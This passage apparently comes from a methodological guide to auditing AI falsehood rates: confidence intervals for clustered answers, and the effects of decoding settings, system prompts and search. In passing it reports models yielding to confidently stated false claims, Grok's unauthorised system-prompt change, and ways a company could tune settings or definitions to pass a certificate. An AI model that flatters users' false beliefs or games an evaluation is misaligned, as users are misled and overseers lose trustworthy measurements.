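A greater risk is that the beta distribution has the wrong shape. With a μ of 2% and a ρ of 0.5, the model predicts that about 471 of 500 prompts will have no false answers and one will have ten. In the running example, 449 prompts had none and five had ten. The system seems to give false answers consistently on a few prompts and occasionally on many others, and a single beta distribution does not describe both patterns well. Any audit that uses this model should compare the predicted and observed counts, which takes a few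 minutes.

The model can also fail when the truth of each answer is unknown. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* used it to infer correct verdicts from a language model's repeated judgments, without human labels. In simulations with 250 items and ten judgments each, nominal 95% intervals for the grader's error rate contained the true value 88% of the time at a ρ of 0.5, but only 36% at 0.9. With a model that treated the judgments as independent, those figures were 1% and 0%. An auditor with reliable grades has an easier task because they only need to estimate the failure rates. If the grader is a language model, people should check a sample of its verdicts.

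Hierarchical models extend the idea to several levels. For prompt i in family j, a simple one is

log[pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)] = α + uⱼ + vᵢ

where pᵢⱼ is the prompt's failure rate, α sets the overall level, uⱼ is the family's deviation from it and vᵢ the prompt's own deviation. Both deviations usually follow normal distributions whose spread the model estimates from the data. Families with few answers borrow information from the others, which statisticians call partial pooling.

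In their report for NIST, Keller and colleagues call such models generalized linear mixed models and found that they gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did. Mixed models require more assumptions, but NIST notes that they also provide some ways to check those assumptions. The data covered 22 language models, whose combined results helped show which questions were hard. An audit of one system has less data to pool, so it will probably gain less from this method.

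*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, uses Bayesian versions of these models and recommends them even for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. A Bayesian analysis can report the probability that the falsehood rate is below 3%, which is useful for a decision near a threshold. But the auditor has to choose prior distributions and check that the computation has converged. When there are few failures, the priors can strongly affect the verdict, so the auditor should publish them and show the result under at least one alternative set of priors.

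With a hierarchical model, it is also easy to mistakenly report the rate for a typical prompt, which α describes, instead of the falsehood rate, which is an average over all prompts. If α is −6 and the deviations have a combined standard deviation of 3, the typical prompt produces a falsehood 0.25% of the time, but the average rate is 4.3%. The auditor must average the predicted rates over the deviations before comparing the result with a threshold.

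To use any of these models, the auditor needs to know which prompts belong together. If nobody recorded this, the auditor can try to infer the groups from the text. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, group prompts by their embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) and fit a hierarchical model to the groups. Grouping by similar meaning is only a substitute for a record of which prompts have a common origin.

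For most certificates, a Wilson interval computed with the effective sample size is a reasonable way to decide whether the system passes, and it is simple enough for an outsider to recompute. A beta-binomial or hierarchical model is a useful check. If the two methods give different verdicts, the audit is too small or the failures are too unevenly spread to support a certificate.

### When the audit finds no false answers

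If the true falsehood rate is p, the chance of finding no false answers among n independent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance is 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 300 independent answers, this gives 1.0%. If the 300 answers consist of ten fully correlated answers to each of 30 prompts, the audit has only 30 independent observations and the limit rises to 9.5%. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval uses 0.025 instead of 0.05, which raises the limits to 1.2% and 11.6%.

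Most audits lie between these extremes, but an auditor who finds no errors cannot estimate where, because there are no false answers to show whether errors cluster. The auditor therefore has to fix ρ beforehand, from a pilot with harder questions or from earlier audits of similar systems. For 30 prompts with ten answers each, the one-sided limits are as follows.

| ρ fixed beforehand | Limit from the beta-binomial model | Limit from the effective sample size |
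|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 5.3% |
| 0.9 | 7.5% | 8.7% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% |

The columns differ because the chance of seeing no errors depends not only on the variance but also, even for a given ρ, on how the failure rates are distributed. If some prompts fail about half the time and all others never fail, a ρ of 0.5 gives a limit of 5.0%, compared with 3.4% under the beta-binomial model. An auditor who finds no errors cannot tell from the results which of these distributions applies.

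Counting each prompt once avoids the problem. The chance that all ten answers to a prompt are true cannot be higher than the chance that a single answer is true, so the limit of 9.5% holds for any correlation ρ, as long as the auditor drew the prompts independently. If there are no false answers, 99 independent prompts are enough for a one-sided limit below 3%, no matter how often the auditor repeated them. If the prompts come in families, the auditor should count families instead.

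A test with no failures is weaker evidence that a system passes when the failure-rate threshold is lower. Kaur calculates that a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would have no failures on 520 independent prompts 59% of the time. The result still supports an upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate, and reporting that limit is more informative than saying only that the test found no failures.

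### Four flagged prompts out of 328

In Anthropic's test of Claude 2, 4 of 328 prompts were flagged, which gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt, not the rate per response. Because each prompt had five responses, a reader can still narrow down the rate per response.

If each flagged prompt had at least one harmful response and no other prompt had any, then between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, a rate of 0.24% to 1.22%. With one harmful response per flagged prompt, the interval for the response rate would be about 0.07% to 0.62%. With five, responses to the same prompt would be fully correlated, so the interval would be 0.33% to 3.09%, the same as for prompts. At a threshold of 1%, the system would pass in the first case but not in the second.

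Kaur reports that, according to Anthropic, in one of the four cases the model was disrupted in about half of the sampled responses. That suggests something between the extremes, at least for that prompt.

The chance that one response is harmful cannot exceed the chance that at least one of five is, so the 3.09% upper limit for prompts also holds for responses, though it is probably much too high. This shortcut would be useless in the 5,000-answer example, because 51 of the 500 prompts (10.2%) produced at least one false answer.

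### How to spot a wrong interval

A reader can often find mistakes without access to the data.

| What the published result shows | What may have gone wrong |
|---|---|
| Thousands of answers, but no number of prompts or families | The auditor treated all answers as independent |
| "±" or error bars without a label | The bars show one standard error, and readers take them for a 95% interval |
| Resampling within prompts only | The interval leaves out the chance in which prompts the auditor drew |
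| A lower limit below zero, or an interval of 0% to 0% | The auditor used the normal formula or the bootstrap with too few failures |
| A multiplier of 1.96 with ten clusters | The interval ignores how poorly ten clusters show the spread |
| Failures counted by prompt and divided by the number of answers | The rate applies to neither prompts nor answers |

Arawjo found in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that most AI companies that publish error bars show one standard error on each side, often without labelling them as such. Such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time, and a reader has to double its length to get an approximate 95% interval. Arawjo also cites an Anthropic label, "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", which doesn't specify whether the bars are standard errors or confidence intervals. Taken literally,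 it means that the interval applies only to the problems tested. For the 5,000-answer example with a ρ of 0.5, resampling within prompts would give a standard error of 0.14 points instead of 0.46.

Miller recommends publishing the number of clusters next to the number of questions. With it, a reader can check whether an interval is too narrow for the number of prompts. If the published 95% margin is m, the number of independent answers it implies is

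p(1 − p) × (1.96 / m)²

For a rate of 2%, a margin of 0.39 points implies about 5,000 independent answers. If the audit used 500 prompts, each would have had to provide as much information as ten independent answers. Repeated answers to one prompt can't provide more information than 1/ρ independent ones, so ρ could be at most 0.1. Measured values for factual questions have been at least 0.5, so the auditor almost certainly pooled the repeated answers as if they were independent. A margin of 0.91 points implies 909 independent answers, or 1.8 per prompt, which is possible if ρ is no higher than 0.55.

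## How decoding settings and system prompts change the falsehood rate

A correct interval describes only the configuration the auditor ran. A service's operator can change the temperature, reasoning effort or system prompt within minutes, without changing the model. In published experiments, changing the temperature usually moved error rates by a few percentage points at most, in no consistent direction. Changing the reasoning effort or the wording of instructions moved them by about 20 points in some tests and hardly at all in others.

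Most of these experiments used hard or misleading questions, on which models were wrong far more often than a system near a 3% threshold would be. The results show which settings can matter, but an auditor cannot use them to predict how much a particular system's falsehood rate would change.

### Temperature, hardware and software in the RIKER study

The largest experiment on temperature comes from the company Kamiwaza AI. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 models with public weights at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. The study covered three document lengths and three types of hardware, with eight runs at each temperature and more than 4,000 runs in total.

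Its method, RIKER, starts with a database of invented facts. A program then uses templates to write documents from the database, so the correct answer to every question is known in advance and no language model has to grade the results. Some are trick questions about people or things that appear in none of the documents, or about details that a document leaves out. The fabrication rate is the share of these questions for which the model invents an answer.

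Roig compared the four temperatures in 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware.

| Measure | Temperature 0 was best | 0.4, 0.7 or 1.0 was best |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54 (60%) | 36 (40%) |
| Finding a fact in one document | 42 (47%) | 48 (53%) |
| Combining facts from several documents | 51 (57%) | 39 (43%) |
| Avoiding fabrication | 42 (47%) | 48 (53%) |

Roig concludes that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models. But the last column combines three temperatures, so temperature 0 would come first in only 25% of cases even if temperature made no difference and all four scores were equally noisy.

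However, the scores were probably not equally noisy. Eight runs at temperature 0 produce nearly the same answers each time, while averaging eight runs at a higher temperature removes some of the noise from random token choice. The score at temperature 0 is therefore more likely to be the best or worst of the four. In the extreme case, where the other three scores were identical, it would come first half the time by chance. The fabrication result is thus compatible with temperature having no effect on average, and the overall accuracy result is weak evidence for temperature 0.

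The size of the differences matters more to an auditor than how often each temperature performed best. With the shortest documents, overall accuracy typically differed by about 2 points between a model's best and worst temperatures. The difference reached 8.8 points for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, and 7.9 points for Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest.

GLM 4.5, the model that fabricated least, comes closest to what a certificate would require. It invented answers to 1.19% of the trick questions under the most favourable combination of temperature and hardware, and to 1.88% at temperature 0 on AMD servers. Most of the published rates are multiples of 1/1,008, which suggests that there were 126 trick questions, each asked eight times. If so, a single question that the model gets wrong on every run would add 0.79 points, more than the difference between the two rates. Even this very large study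 is too small to show how temperature affects a system with so few errors.

#### Differences between servers

Seven models ran at temperature 0 on both Nvidia and AMD servers, and each model's overall accuracy differed by 0.24 to 0.94 points between the two. For six of them, Roig also reports how much accuracy varied across the four temperatures on one type of server, and this spread was 1.3 to 9.4 times as large as the hardware difference. Chance alone would make the range of four measurements 1.8 times the gap between two, on average. But five of the six ratios were above 3, so temperature probably mattered more than hardware.

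Fabrication rates varied more between servers. Qwen3 235B had a rate of 22.8% on Nvidia hardware and 20.2% on AMD hardware. The Nvidia figure is an average of two servers of the same type, which had rates of 24.0% and 21.6%. The 2.6-point gap between Nvidia and AMD was hardly larger than the 2.4-point gap between the two Nvidia servers.

DeepSeek V3.1 was an exception. With the shortest documents, it invented answers to 14.38% of the trick questions on the AMD servers at temperatures 0, 0.4 and 0.7. On the Nvidia servers, its rate rose with temperature from 6.35% to 8.43%. If a certificate required a rate below 10%, the model would have passed on the Nvidia servers and failed on the AMD servers.

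Roig suspects the software was the cause. The AMD servers ran a version of the serving program vLLM built in October 2025, while the Nvidia servers ran one downloaded in December. In earlier work, Roig had seen the same model do worse on Nvidia hardware, but could not reproduce the difference once both sides used the same version of vLLM. The study does not report a rerun with matching versions that would test this explanation. No other model showed a comparable gap, and DeepSeek V3.1 behaved normally on the AMD servers when the documents were longer.

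### Why studies of temperature disagree

Fan and colleagues found that temperature made almost no difference to hallucination rates in their multi-turn test, HalluHard. GLM-4.7 averaged 77.1% at temperature 0, 77.2% at 0.6 and 77.5% at 1. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 60.0% at temperature 0 and 59.6% at 1. Rates within single subjects changed by up to 4.8 points without any pattern. Each of those rates comes from only 100 or 200 conversations, so chance could easily explain these changes.

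By contrast, Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, found that accuracy always fell as temperature rose. They tested five models on three sets of factual questions and collected ten answers to each question at every temperature from 0.2 to 2.0. The smaller models sometimes lost more than 60% of their accuracy.

But the test used only questions that the model had answered correctly at temperature 0, with 1,000 selected for each model and question set. Accuracy therefore started at 100% and could only fall. The test left out the questions that the model had got wrong, some of which it might have answered correctly at a higher temperature.

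Suppose a test has 100 questions, and at temperature 1 the model gives its more common answer to each question 60% of the time and a second answer 40% of the time. The more common answer is right on 50 of the questions, and the second answer is right on the other 50.

| Questions | Correct at temperature 0 | Correct at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 on which the favourite answer is right | 100% | 60% |
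| 50 on which the second answer is right | 0% | 40% |
| All 100 | 50% | 50% |

A study that keeps only the first 50 questions would report a fall of 40 points, although temperature has no effect on the test as a whole. Keeping only the other 50 would make a high temperature look helpful. Fastowski and colleagues set out to measure how easily a correct answer gives way to another one, and their results show this, but not how the falsehood rate of a service would change.

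The example also suggests why raising the temperature does not consistently raise or lower the falsehood rate. Temperature matters mainly on questions where the model gives substantial probability to more than one answer, and its effect depends on how often the most likely answer to those questions is correct. This varies between models and subjects, so an auditor cannot assume that temperature 0 gives the lowest or the highest falsehood rate.

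Chance may also explain the differences between temperatures in a small study of a different task. Indukuri and Agrawal (2026), in *Grounded Optimization*, had GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, rewrite 25 invented résumés to suit job advertisements. Without any safeguards, the number of detected fabrications per résumé was 2.48 at temperature 0, 2.12 at 0.3, 1.72 at 0.7 and 1.80 at 1.0. The 95% margin at temperature 0 was ±1.50, too wide to conclude that higher temperatures reduce fabrication.

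### When temperature 0 is unavailable or causes endless answers

Some services do not let users choose the temperature, and some models can work poorly at low values. Fan and colleagues could not set the temperature for OpenAI's GPT-5 models. They left Google's Gemini 3 models at the default of 1.0 because Google warns that lower values can cause loops or worse performance. Dasu and colleagues, who tested models on impossible programming requests, ran MiniMax-M2.7 at the developer's recommended setting of 1.0 because at temperature 0 it kept reasoning and never reached an answer.

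Roig found that some models fell into endless repetition when given long documents, and that this was nearly always most frequent at temperature 0. GLM 4.7 did this in 2.59% of its answers at temperature 0 and 0.05% at temperature 1. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 14.05% and 2.05%. At temperature 0, a model always picks the most likely token, so nothing interrupts a repetition once it has become the most likely continuation.

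An answer that never ends may contain no false statement. The auditor has to decide beforehand whether to count it as false, count it as a separate kind of failure or exclude it from the total. If the threshold is 3% and 2.59% of answers are endless, this choice alone could decide the verdict.

### Reasoning effort and the output limit

Operators and users can often choose how much a reasoning model reasons before it answers. Fan and colleagues varied this setting on their legal questions, where they graded up to five claims from each of 300 answers. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other figures.

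| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate | Claims graded | Hallucinated claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 46.4% | 1,267 | 1.96 |
| | Low | 28.8% | 1,449 | 1.39 |
| | Medium | 33.5% | 1,472 | 1.64 |
| | High | 25.7% | 1,477 | 1.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Low | 46.2% | 1,184 | 1.82 |
| | Medium | 44.7% | 1,389 | 2.07 |
| | High | 44.8% | 1,454 | 2.17 |

Going from no reasoning to low effort cut GPT-5.2's falsehood rate by 17.6 points. The 4.7-point rise from low to medium effort is less certain. If claims from one conversation are correlated enough to give a design effect of 3.2, as in the earlier illustration for this test, the rise is only about 1.5 standard errors, compared with more than five for the initial drop.

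For Opus 4.5, the falsehood rate hardly changed from low to high effort, but users received more false claims per answer because the answers contained more claims. The number per answer rose by 19%, and the real increase was probably larger, since the graders never took more than five claims from an answer. An audit would miss this if it reported only the share of claims that were false, without the length of the answers or the share of answers with at least one false claim.

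The effect of reasoning also depends on the subject. Switching GPT-5.2 from no reasoning to medium effort lowered its falsehood rate by 12.9 points on legal questions and by 4.1 on research questions, but raised it by 1.3 on medical guidelines. DeepSeek's reasoning mode did no better on average than its ordinary mode (76.8% versus 75.8%). Reporting "default settings" is not specific enough, because the default was medium effort for GPT-5.2 and high effort for Opus 4.5. If a certificate lists only "default", the company can also change what that means.

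A model's reasoning counts toward its output limit, the maximum number of tokens it may generate for one answer. Dasu and colleagues found that MiniMax-M3 reached a limit of 16,384 tokens on 28 of 361 prompts without giving an answer. They treated those cases as failures, which added about five points to the model's hallucination rate. When they raised the limit to 131,072 tokens, the model finished 23 of the 28 answers. A company could therefore change its measured rate by adjusting a limit that appears to affect only cost.

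### System prompts

A system prompt can tell a model to be brief, play a character, admit uncertainty or always give an answer. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of leaked and published system prompts, describes these prompts as the main control that product teams have over a model, and one that they rarely publish. It also found that the prompts consist mostly of operating instructions rather than statements about values, and that companies revise them from version to version. An auditor who uses a developer interface may be testing the model without the system prompt that the public product uses.

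#### Brevity and confident users

The most direct experiment on system prompts comes from Giskard, a company that sells AI testing. In *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), 17 models answered 876 questions, mostly based on satirical articles, in English, French and Spanish. One question asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. No country had such a plan, and a good answer would say so. Of the 876 questions, 430 came with either a neutral system prompt, such as "Your task is to answer questions asked by the user", or none. The other 446 came with a system prompt that asked for a short answer. Three language models graded each answer by majority vote.

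Eleven of the 17 models did significantly worse when told to be brief, with drops of up to 20%. In a company blog post, *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Dora (2025) suggests that correcting a false assumption takes more words than going along with it. A model that must be brief then has to choose between a short false answer and a refusal that seems unhelpful.

If this explanation is right, brevity should do less harm on questions without a false assumption. "In which year did the treaty come into force?" can be answered in a few words, and a longer answer gives the model more chances to make mistakes. *HalluScore* (2026), a benchmark of Arabic questions, offers some support. Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet averaged more than 20 words per answer and tended to give more partly false answers than GPT-5 and o3, which averaged fewer than eight. But these models differ in much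 more than length. To find out how brevity affects a particular service, an auditor would have to test the same model with both instructions on the questions that service's users ask.

Le Jeune and colleagues also varied whether the user presented false or controversial claims tentatively ("I heard somewhere that...") or confidently ("My teacher, who's extremely smart, explained to me that..."). Ten of the 17 models corrected the claims significantly less often when the user sounded confident, by up to 15%.

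The two weaknesses often occurred in different models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did significantly worse with brief instructions, but the user's confidence made no significant difference to them. GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 Max showed the reverse. A model that withstands one change of wording may therefore be vulnerable to another, so testing a single variation cannot show that a system is robust to prompts in general. All of these models are now old, and the study deliberately left out reasoning models.

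The user's tone also matters when an auditor writes questions, because the operator controls the system prompt but not how certain users sound. An audit that uses only neutrally worded questions may understate the falsehood rate for users who already believe something false.

#### Personas, guessing and permission to abstain

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, tested whether instructions can make a model fail on questions it can answer. They gave three small models two sets of trivia questions and kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six. They then asked these questions again with four kinds of instructions. The table shows how often the answers became wrong on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries.

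| Instructions | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic, for instance with the rule "Do not speculate" | 7.1% | 10.6% | 9.2% |
| Be completely truthful | 8.2% | 11.9% | 9.7% |
| A persona, such as a hesitant speaker | 9.0% | 12.6% | 12.5% |
| A student who should guess and only needs to pass | 9.0% | 13.9% | 12.3% |

As in the temperature study by Fastowski and colleagues, the way the questions were selected meant that performance could only get worse. The original test also showed the model three example questions with answers, while the later ones showed only one, so part of the loss may not be due to the instructions. Comparing the rows with each other is fairer. The prompt that encouraged guessing produced about 30% more errors than the realistic prompts. The same proportional increase would raise a system's falsehood rate from 2.5% to about 3.3%, which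 would cross the threshold. The differences were smaller on TriviaQA, the other question set. The guessing prompt also contained deliberate spelling mistakes and a story about two students, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of permission to guess.

The models often failed on different questions under different instructions. For each pair of instruction types, Simhi and colleagues divided the number of questions that failed under both by the number that failed under at least one. The results ranged from 0.29 to 0.47. If both types caused equally many errors, only 45% to 64% of the questions that failed under one also failed under the other. Two system prompts can therefore have the same falsehood rate and still mislead different users. An operator who corrects the errors found under an old prompt cannot assume that the correction will cover the errors under a new one.

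The realistic prompts come closest to giving the model permission to say that it does not know. They had the lowest or joint lowest error rate in five of the six comparisons across the two question sets. But the researchers counted every response that did not match the expected answer as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know", so the study could not show the main benefit of abstaining.

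An audit has to decide how to count questions that the system declines to answer. Suppose a system gives 30 false answers to 1,000 questions, a rate of 3%. With a new prompt that permits it to abstain, it declines 200 questions and gives 20 false answers to the other 800. The rate is then 2% of all questions but 2.5% of the questions it answered. Both figures are valid, but a company could choose whichever looks better unless the auditor fixes the definition beforehand. Reporting the share of declined questions next to the falsehood rate would also show whether the system lowered its rate by answering fewer questions.

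#### Rules against invention and the framing of a request

In the résumé study, Indukuri and Agrawal told GPT-4.1-nano not to invent companies, not to change details of education and to keep every bullet point. At temperature 0, these rules reduced detected fabrications from 2.48 per résumé to none. The job advertisements were designed to tempt the model into inventing experience, which left a lot of room for improvement. With no fabrications detected in 25 résumés, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the share of résumés with a detectable fabrication is still 11%. The automatic checks covered only a few specific kinds of invention and could not detect exaggerated achievements, for instance.

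The wording of the user's request can matter as much as the system prompt. Dasu and colleagues divided their 270 impossible programming requests among ten frames. Models invented code 64% of the time when the request sounded like routine work, such as an example for a company's internal documents, and 43% of the time when it began "I'm learning" the language, a difference of 21 points (95% interval 8 to 34). Each frame contained different requests, but the order of the frames stayed the same after a correction for the type of request. The 17 models include several from 2026, so this sensitivity is not limited to older models.

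Other wording changes have little effect. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026), a November study of how often language models name the wrong authors for academic papers, compared its original prompt with two variants. One of them stressed care and accuracy and presented the task as helping a researcher learn. Average hallucination rates hardly changed, and the models made more mistakes about rarely cited papers under all three prompts. Asking a model to be careful may do little when it lacks the fact, but it can follow a rule such as "do not create a company".

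#### A prompt change in a public service

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said that someone had changed the bot's system prompt without authorisation to direct its response on a political topic. The company then began publishing Grok's system prompts. An audit from the week before would have been out of date, even though only the system prompt had changed.

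The case also shows a limit of random sampling. If the bot had raised the subject of the new instruction only when asked about it, an audit with no questions on that subject might have missed the change. Comparing the current system prompt word for word with the audited one would have revealed the change immediately and with almost no effort.

### What an auditor may assume about each setting

| Setting | Reasonable assumption | What the auditor should test or record |
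|---|---|---|
| Temperature | The effect is usually small, but its direction is unknown | Test at the temperature of the service, and separately at any other temperature that the claim covers |
| Type of hardware | Rates are similar if the software is the same | Repeat some prompts on each type, especially trick questions |
| Serving software | None, because one version may behave differently with one model | Record the version and repeat part of the audit after an update |
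| Reasoning effort | None, because the effect differs by model and subject | Test every level that users can select, and report the length of answers |
| Output limit | It matters little if every answer finishes | Count unfinished answers and decide beforehand how to grade them |
| System prompt | None, even if another model was unaffected by the same change | Test with the exact prompt of the service and keep a copy |
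| Wording of users' questions | Neutral questions may understate the rate | Draw questions in the users' own words, including confident false claims |

Temperature's effect on the falsehood rate is usually small in percentage points. A one-point shift hardly matters for a model that is wrong 60% of the time, but a rise from 2.5% to 3.5% would reverse the verdict. An auditor who assumes that temperature has little effect therefore needs a result well below the threshold. If the upper limit is 2.9%, even a setting with a small expected effect needs its own test.

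## How retrieval and tool access change the falsehood rate

Access to a search engine can change a system's falsehood rate by tens of percentage points, far more than temperature usually does. In most published comparisons, search lowers the rate, but on some kinds of question it has no effect or raises it. The rate can also change while the model, its settings and its system prompt stay the same, because other people edit the web pages the system uses.

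### Where a falsehood can enter

Retrieval means supplying the model with documents before or while it answers. They may come from the web, through a search tool that the model can call, or from the operator's own database. Suppose a user asks what it costs to renew a Canadian passport. The system can go wrong at five points:

1. The model decides whether to search. If it answers from memory, it may give last year's fee.
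2. It writes a query. If the query leaves out the country, the results may be about another one.
3. The search engine returns pages from its index, which is its stored copy of the web. Its copy of the official page may predate the latest increase.
4. The software passes some of that text to the model. The fee may be in a table or PDF file that it leaves out.
5. The model writes the answer. It may give the child's fee as the adult's, even if it received the right page.

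Searching at step 1 can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the question. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that search raised accuracy on answerable questions by an average of 24.0% but lowered accuracy in declining unanswerable ones by 12.8%. The net effect on a service therefore depends on what share of its users' questions have no answer.

An auditor often cannot tell from the final answer which step failed. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts reviewed a system that answers questions about scholarly papers. Retrieval failures most often appeared as a claim that information was unavailable when the paper contained it, and the experts struggled to diagnose them without comparing the answer with the paper. To trace such errors, an auditor needs a log of the queries, the results and the text that reached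 the model. The grading rules should also count "I could not find the fee" as an abstention and "the government has not published a fee" as a falsehood if a fee has been published.

### The same questions with search on and off

Fan and colleagues ran two models with and without web search on HalluHard, their test with three-turn conversations. The rates below include both false claims and claims with a wrong citation.

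| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking, search off | Search on | Claude Opus 4.5, search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved the average falsehood rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by 29% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Opus 4.5 went from the higher rate of the two to the lower, so a test without search would have misled someone choosing a model for a service that has it.

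Two of the eight rates rose with search, but chance could explain both increases. Opus 4.5's 3.3-point increase in programming is about 1.3 standard errors, even if we treat all 600 answers in each condition as independent. GPT-5.2-thinking's 2.1-point increase on legal cases is about 0.7 standard errors with the design effect of 3.2 assumed earlier for this test. Comparing the results question by question might give a clearer answer. The averages show that search helps much more in some subjects than in others, since it lowered Opus 4.5's rate by more than 50 points on research and medical questions.

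For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also published the share of claims with a wrong reference. Subtracting this share from the total gives the share of claims that cited a correct source but misreported it.

| Configuration | Wrong reference | Correct reference, unsupported content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking, search off | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, search on | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
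| Claude Opus 4.5, search off | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search on | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

For GPT-5.2-thinking, nearly all of the improvement came from better references. The share of claims that misreported a correct source hardly changed, although many more claims now had a correct source. Among claims with a correct reference, the unsupported share fell from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 74% to 24% for Opus 4.5. Fan and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to their choice of sources. Claude cited more encyclopedic pages, while GPT more often retrieved research papers, many of which are available mainly as PDF files that the models could not open from the search results.

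An auditor who only checked whether the references were correct would have missed 88% of GPT-5.2-thinking's hallucinated claims with search on.

Clustering is also a problem when counting bad links. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 4.8% of the links from eight models with search were fabricated. For two deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, the rate was 10.7%. Google's agent fabricated 13.3% of its links and OpenAI's 3.5%. The pooled rate is closer to Google's because its agent cited 113 links per query, compared with 41 for OpenAI's. The published interval for the two agents, 10.2% to 11.2%, is about as wide as 15,000 independent links would give. At those citation rates, that many links would have come from only about 100 queries per agent, so the correct interval is probably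 much wider.

### Browsing in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety and testing, gives error rates per claim with browsing on and off. The prompts came from LongFact, which asks for detailed answers about concepts or particular objects, and FActScore, which asks for biographies of notable people. An older OpenAI model, o3, listed the claims in each answer and checked them on the web.

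OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking without browsing had error rates of 1.1% on concepts, 1.4% on objects and 3.7% on biographies. With browsing, the rates were 0.7%, 0.8% and 1.0%. An audit that allowed error rates of up to 3% would fail the model on biographies without browsing and pass it with browsing.

The choice of questions mattered even more. On prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing on, OpenAI found errors in 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims, more than four times the rate on any of the public tests. Part of that gap may come from grading, because the procedures differed and the grader for the ChatGPT conversations agreed with people on only 75% of claims. Even so, a developer could truthfully advertise an error rate of 1% or less for a system whose error rate in use is several times higher.

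The hallucination sections of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) report error rates on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI warns that the absolute rates are much higher than in ordinary use. Neither section compares results with and without search, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement depends on it.

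Independent tests often evaluate models only with tools or only without them. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) excludes tools because it measures what models can recall. *LongSearchEval* (2026) gives every model the same search tool. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 2.9 points higher than GPT-6 Luna Pro on that test, but the 95% interval ran from −5.7 to 12.0, so the test does not establish which is better. Across models, the average number of searches ranged from 9 to 22, and the amount of text read varied tenfold. Reporting that a model had web search therefore does not fully describe its configuration, even when the tool is the same.

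### A daily audit of news assistants

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about the day's news over 14 days in February 2026. Each question had five options and came from a BBC article in one of six languages. Four of the chatbots answered more than 90% correctly. Accuracy was 89% to 97% with search and 51% to 61% when the researchers switched it off.

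These conditions favour the chatbots, because search engines index the BBC well and a chatbot can eliminate unlikely options. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, a summary of the study from deeplearning.ai, reports that accuracy was 11 to 22 points lower when the chatbots had to answer in their own words.

According to the summary, retrieval failed in 38.8% of the errors. In another 32.7%, the chatbot found a relevant page whose details differed from those in the BBC article. When the chatbots found a correct source, they almost always extracted the right answer.

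In HalluHard, by contrast, when models could search, most of their errors on the research questions came from misreporting a correct source. The difference probably comes from the tasks. Answering a news question requires one detail from a short article, while HalluHard requires long answers with many citations, often to technical papers. An auditor therefore cannot assume that better search, or a more careful model, would remove most of a particular system's errors.

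Some of the 32.7% may not be falsehoods. If a death toll rises during the day, a chatbot may report a newer figure from another outlet, which would not match the answer key but could be right. A grader should check the page the chatbot used before counting such an answer as false.

The chatbots were correct 79% of the time in Hindi, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. Suzgun and colleagues found that the chatbots wrote fluent Hindi but cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. A falsehood rate measured on English questions is therefore a poor guide to the rate in other languages, even if the model itself handles those languages well.

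Chatbots that had answered 88% to 96% of the original questions correctly answered only 19% to 70% correctly when the questions were altered to include a wrong detail, such as a mistaken name. The most vulnerable chatbot accepted the invented facts 64% of the time. Search does not reliably protect against a mistake in the query.

Earlier tests by the European Broadcasting Union, which Voronoi summarises, found that AI assistants misrepresented the news in 45% of cases. That figure is not comparable with an error rate on multiple-choice questions, because an answer can misrepresent an article without getting any tested fact wrong.

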